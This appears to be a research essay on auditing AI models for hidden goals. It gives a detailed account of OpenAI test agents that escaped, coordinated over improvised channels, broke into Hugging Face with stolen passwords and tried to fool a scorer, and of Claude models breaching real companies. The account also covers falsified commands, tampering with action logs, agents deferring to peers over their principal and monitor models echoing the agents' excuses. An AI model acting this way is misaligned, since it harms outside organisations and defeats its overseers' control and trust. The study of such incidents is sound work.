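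Assumptions about how machines develop can also mislead. In one comparison, some automated auditors could search all the training data of the model with the planted motive, while others could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents. The auditors with less data did better. Those with all of it assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Their assumption was reasonable but wrong, like the American estimators' belief that Khrushchev would not take such a risk. These examples don't show how often such assumptions mislead auditors.

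Another objection, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, is that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Training a model narrowly for one purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a goal that developed over all of training might be spread more widely. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse, in two models. They ranked the features of each model's internal activity by how closely they were associated with the planted objective, and the right feature came first in all six runs. But the researchers already knew which situations would bring out the objective, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know.

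*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Some training methods damage a model's other abilities. For example, one set of models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" could no longer explain their decisions. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a simple tool for turning activations into words worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Success rates from auditing games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for ordinary models, depending partly on the training method and the tool.

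Auditors have had some success with behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it began its reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

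The training data independently confirmed the explanation, which is rarely possible when someone explains another person's behaviour. But the auditors were explaining a conspicuous habit with a simple cause. A goal a model picked up gradually from millions of examples might leave no such record, so auditors would have to judge for themselves whether they had found it.

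## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (language models using software tools on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. Investigators then had to establish both what the agents were trying to do and what OpenAI had wanted from them, without a known answer to check their conclusions against.

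On 26 August, OpenAI published its own report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. During six days at OpenAI, they examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

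### What the agents were looking for

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

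Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the flags were generated and could calculate them without breaking into anything. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

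The agents were like a student who knows the answer to an exam question, believes the examiner will also mark the working, and breaks into the school to find out how it will be marked. An observer who assumed the student knew that only the answer would be marked could not have explained the break-in. The French analysts who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine had a similar difficulty, because they did not allow for how badly informed Putin was.

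Wijk and colleagues think the attack grew out of this effort to fool the scorer. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs of the test, which might show how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. By 10 July, the day before the attack, most messages on the board were about tricking the scorer. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after the agents it had sent there found no connection to the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

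The investigators also had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive that the labelling model found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
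| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. If 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the groups would be the same size. The conclusion that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer is much safer, because it would hold even if the model had confused the two motives many times.

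OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because at least 86 of the 100 agents had both motives according to the labels above. The search for Hugging Face passwords also began when one agent noticed that the site hosted a dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The agents may have started out looking for useful examples and become more interested in the scorer as they gave up on solving their tasks. Wijk and colleagues better explain why agents that already had the flag kept going.

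Some agents may have had no definite purpose in attacking Hugging Face. They often lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting to share. In such cases, there may be no answer to whether an agent wanted solutions or information about the scorer, because it had not yet settled on what it was looking for.

Several agents risked failing their own task, or made failure almost certain, to get information for the others, so not all of them were simply trying to pass. One with plenty of time left agreed to end its run early after the others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances might be close to zero anyway. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels. If so, helping other agents was partly a trained response, but training could also have given an agent a real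 aim of helping them, much as people can learn to be generous.

### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

The agents' written reasoning has two advantages over people's explanations of their past behaviour. The agents wrote it before or while they acted, so they could not adjust it to fit the outcome. It was also frank. Agents openly planned to fake evidence for the scorer, and at least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and since they described their own cheating in detail, they were probably not trying to make a good impression.

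The agents' actions also matched their reasoning. Agents that wrote about disguising their commands then built tools to do it, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands or results that an agent falsified. All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed better ones.

A bigger difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. These readers made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used a stolen password to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as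 harmless diagnostics. The first reader did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

Using similar models as readers may still have helped. The attackers often understood one another's messages at once, even when the messages seemed to contain far too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the attackers were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Shared priors help people understand one another in a similar way. But a reader that shares an agent's assumptions may also make the same excuses, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

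Even an honest and complete record of an agent's reasoning might not show which of its stated reasons made a difference. Suppose an agent wrote that it would join the attack because others had. To test this, an investigator could restart the agent from the same point with messages saying that the others had refused, as the other teachers did in one version of Milgram's experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not run a test like this on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data.

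The reasoning was also no use to Hugging Face while nobody was reading it. The agents had been writing down their plans since before the attack began, but OpenAI didn't find evidence of their involvement until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it followed up an alert about unusual activity on its own systems.

### An agent that knew it was out of bounds

The first explanations in the press suggested that the agents might have misunderstood what people wanted. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that they may not even have considered their behaviour cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped to write the company's account of the attack and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He found the agents' behaviour on Hugging Face's systems somewhat cautious, and this was a reasonable interpretation of that behaviour.

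The agents' reasoning suggests the opposite. Großmann quotes one agent that called the attack "outside intended scope" but decided to continue. In the original report, the remark illustrates how agents set aside ethical concerns. The agent's reasons for continuing were "task impossible, peers doing it", so it did not think the impossible task had changed what OpenAI wanted. It understood OpenAI's intention correctly but gave more weight to something else.

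Other agents were just as clear. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. A third chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen passwords. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating someone into granting access), and the first dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

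Nobody has counted how many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues had a model check 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from about 285 that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and the model found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with up to about one agent in ten having concluded this if the sample was 30, or about one in four if it was 10. An agent may also have recognised that it was out of bounds without writing this down, or written it down and still have been unsure.

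Many of the attackers therefore probably knew they were acting against OpenAI's wishes, but the evidence does not show that all 700 did. Some may have lost track of whose wishes mattered. Agents on the board gave one another assignments and could veto one another's plans. After finding passwords to another company's service, one agent reasoned that it was free to see what they opened because the board had not prohibited it. It looked to other agents for permission, although OpenAI was its principal.

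### What OpenAI had asked for

The humans' intentions were much easier to establish than the agents' goals. Under the instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach. The test was also meant to show whether a model could exploit the flaw by itself, which a stolen answer could not show. In a separate statement, OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Neither the outside investigators nor Großmann disputes that the attack was unintended.

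OpenAI had an obvious reason to say this afterwards, and Großmann warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct once the outcome is known. But the instructions existed before the attack, and the agents drew the same conclusion from them without knowing how it would end. A verifier hardly needs that evidence, because almost no company would want its test to break into another company. An observer who knew nothing about OpenAI in particular would have guessed its intention correctly.

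As Wijk and colleagues describe them, OpenAI's instructions also did not cover what to do with an impossible task, since nobody meant to set one. OpenAI's coding product runs with standing instructions that encourage models to stay within bounds, while the research models in its tests had shorter, generic instructions. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during the same test. In preliminary experiments, using the product's instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100.

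The product's instructions may not have given the models new information. Many of the agents in July had already worked out that the attack was out of bounds, so such instructions may mainly make a model give more weight to limits it already recognises. The experiments also changed the instructions and the software together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the effect.

OpenAI's wishes were less settled about which shortcuts a model may take in general. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI says that finding shortcuts can be just what it wants from a model, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. During part of the training of the main model behind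 the attack, agents probed off-limits systems at an increasing rate. Someone who inferred OpenAI's wishes from what it rewarded would have concluded that it sometimes approved of this.

OpenAI's staff had also seen a warning. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using a shared software store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and the test continued. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant, though an outsider might think the company had tolerated it. When the principal is a company, a verifier may have to decide whose knowledge and decisions count as the company's.

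### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the tests should have taken place in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration allowed the models to reach real ones.

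Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their environment. That phrase suits the OpenAI agents better, because they had to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet. A model that forces its way past a barrier has some evidence that the people who put it there wanted it to stay inside, while a model that gets through because somebody misconfigured the test may have none.

A break-in is therefore weaker evidence of what these models thought their testers wanted. A model that mistakenly believed its target was an invented company set up for the exercise could attack a real one while still trying to do what the testers wanted. It is harder to know what a model believed once it saw signs that the target was real. It might take them for realistic details of the exercise and continue in good faith, or it might believe them and continue anyway, as many of OpenAI's agents did. A verifier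 who saw only the commands could not tell which had happened.

The models probably differed in what they thought the testers wanted. Paganini reports that three were involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. To establish what each one thought the testers wanted, an investigator would have to find where that evidence appeared in its transcript and compare its reasoning before and after.

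The base rate gave the models good reason to expect a fictional target. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to the disclosure quoted in Willison (2026). If the review missed none and the other targets were all invented, a model that always assumed its target was fictional would have been wrong only in the six runs that involved a real organisation, or about once in 23,500 runs.
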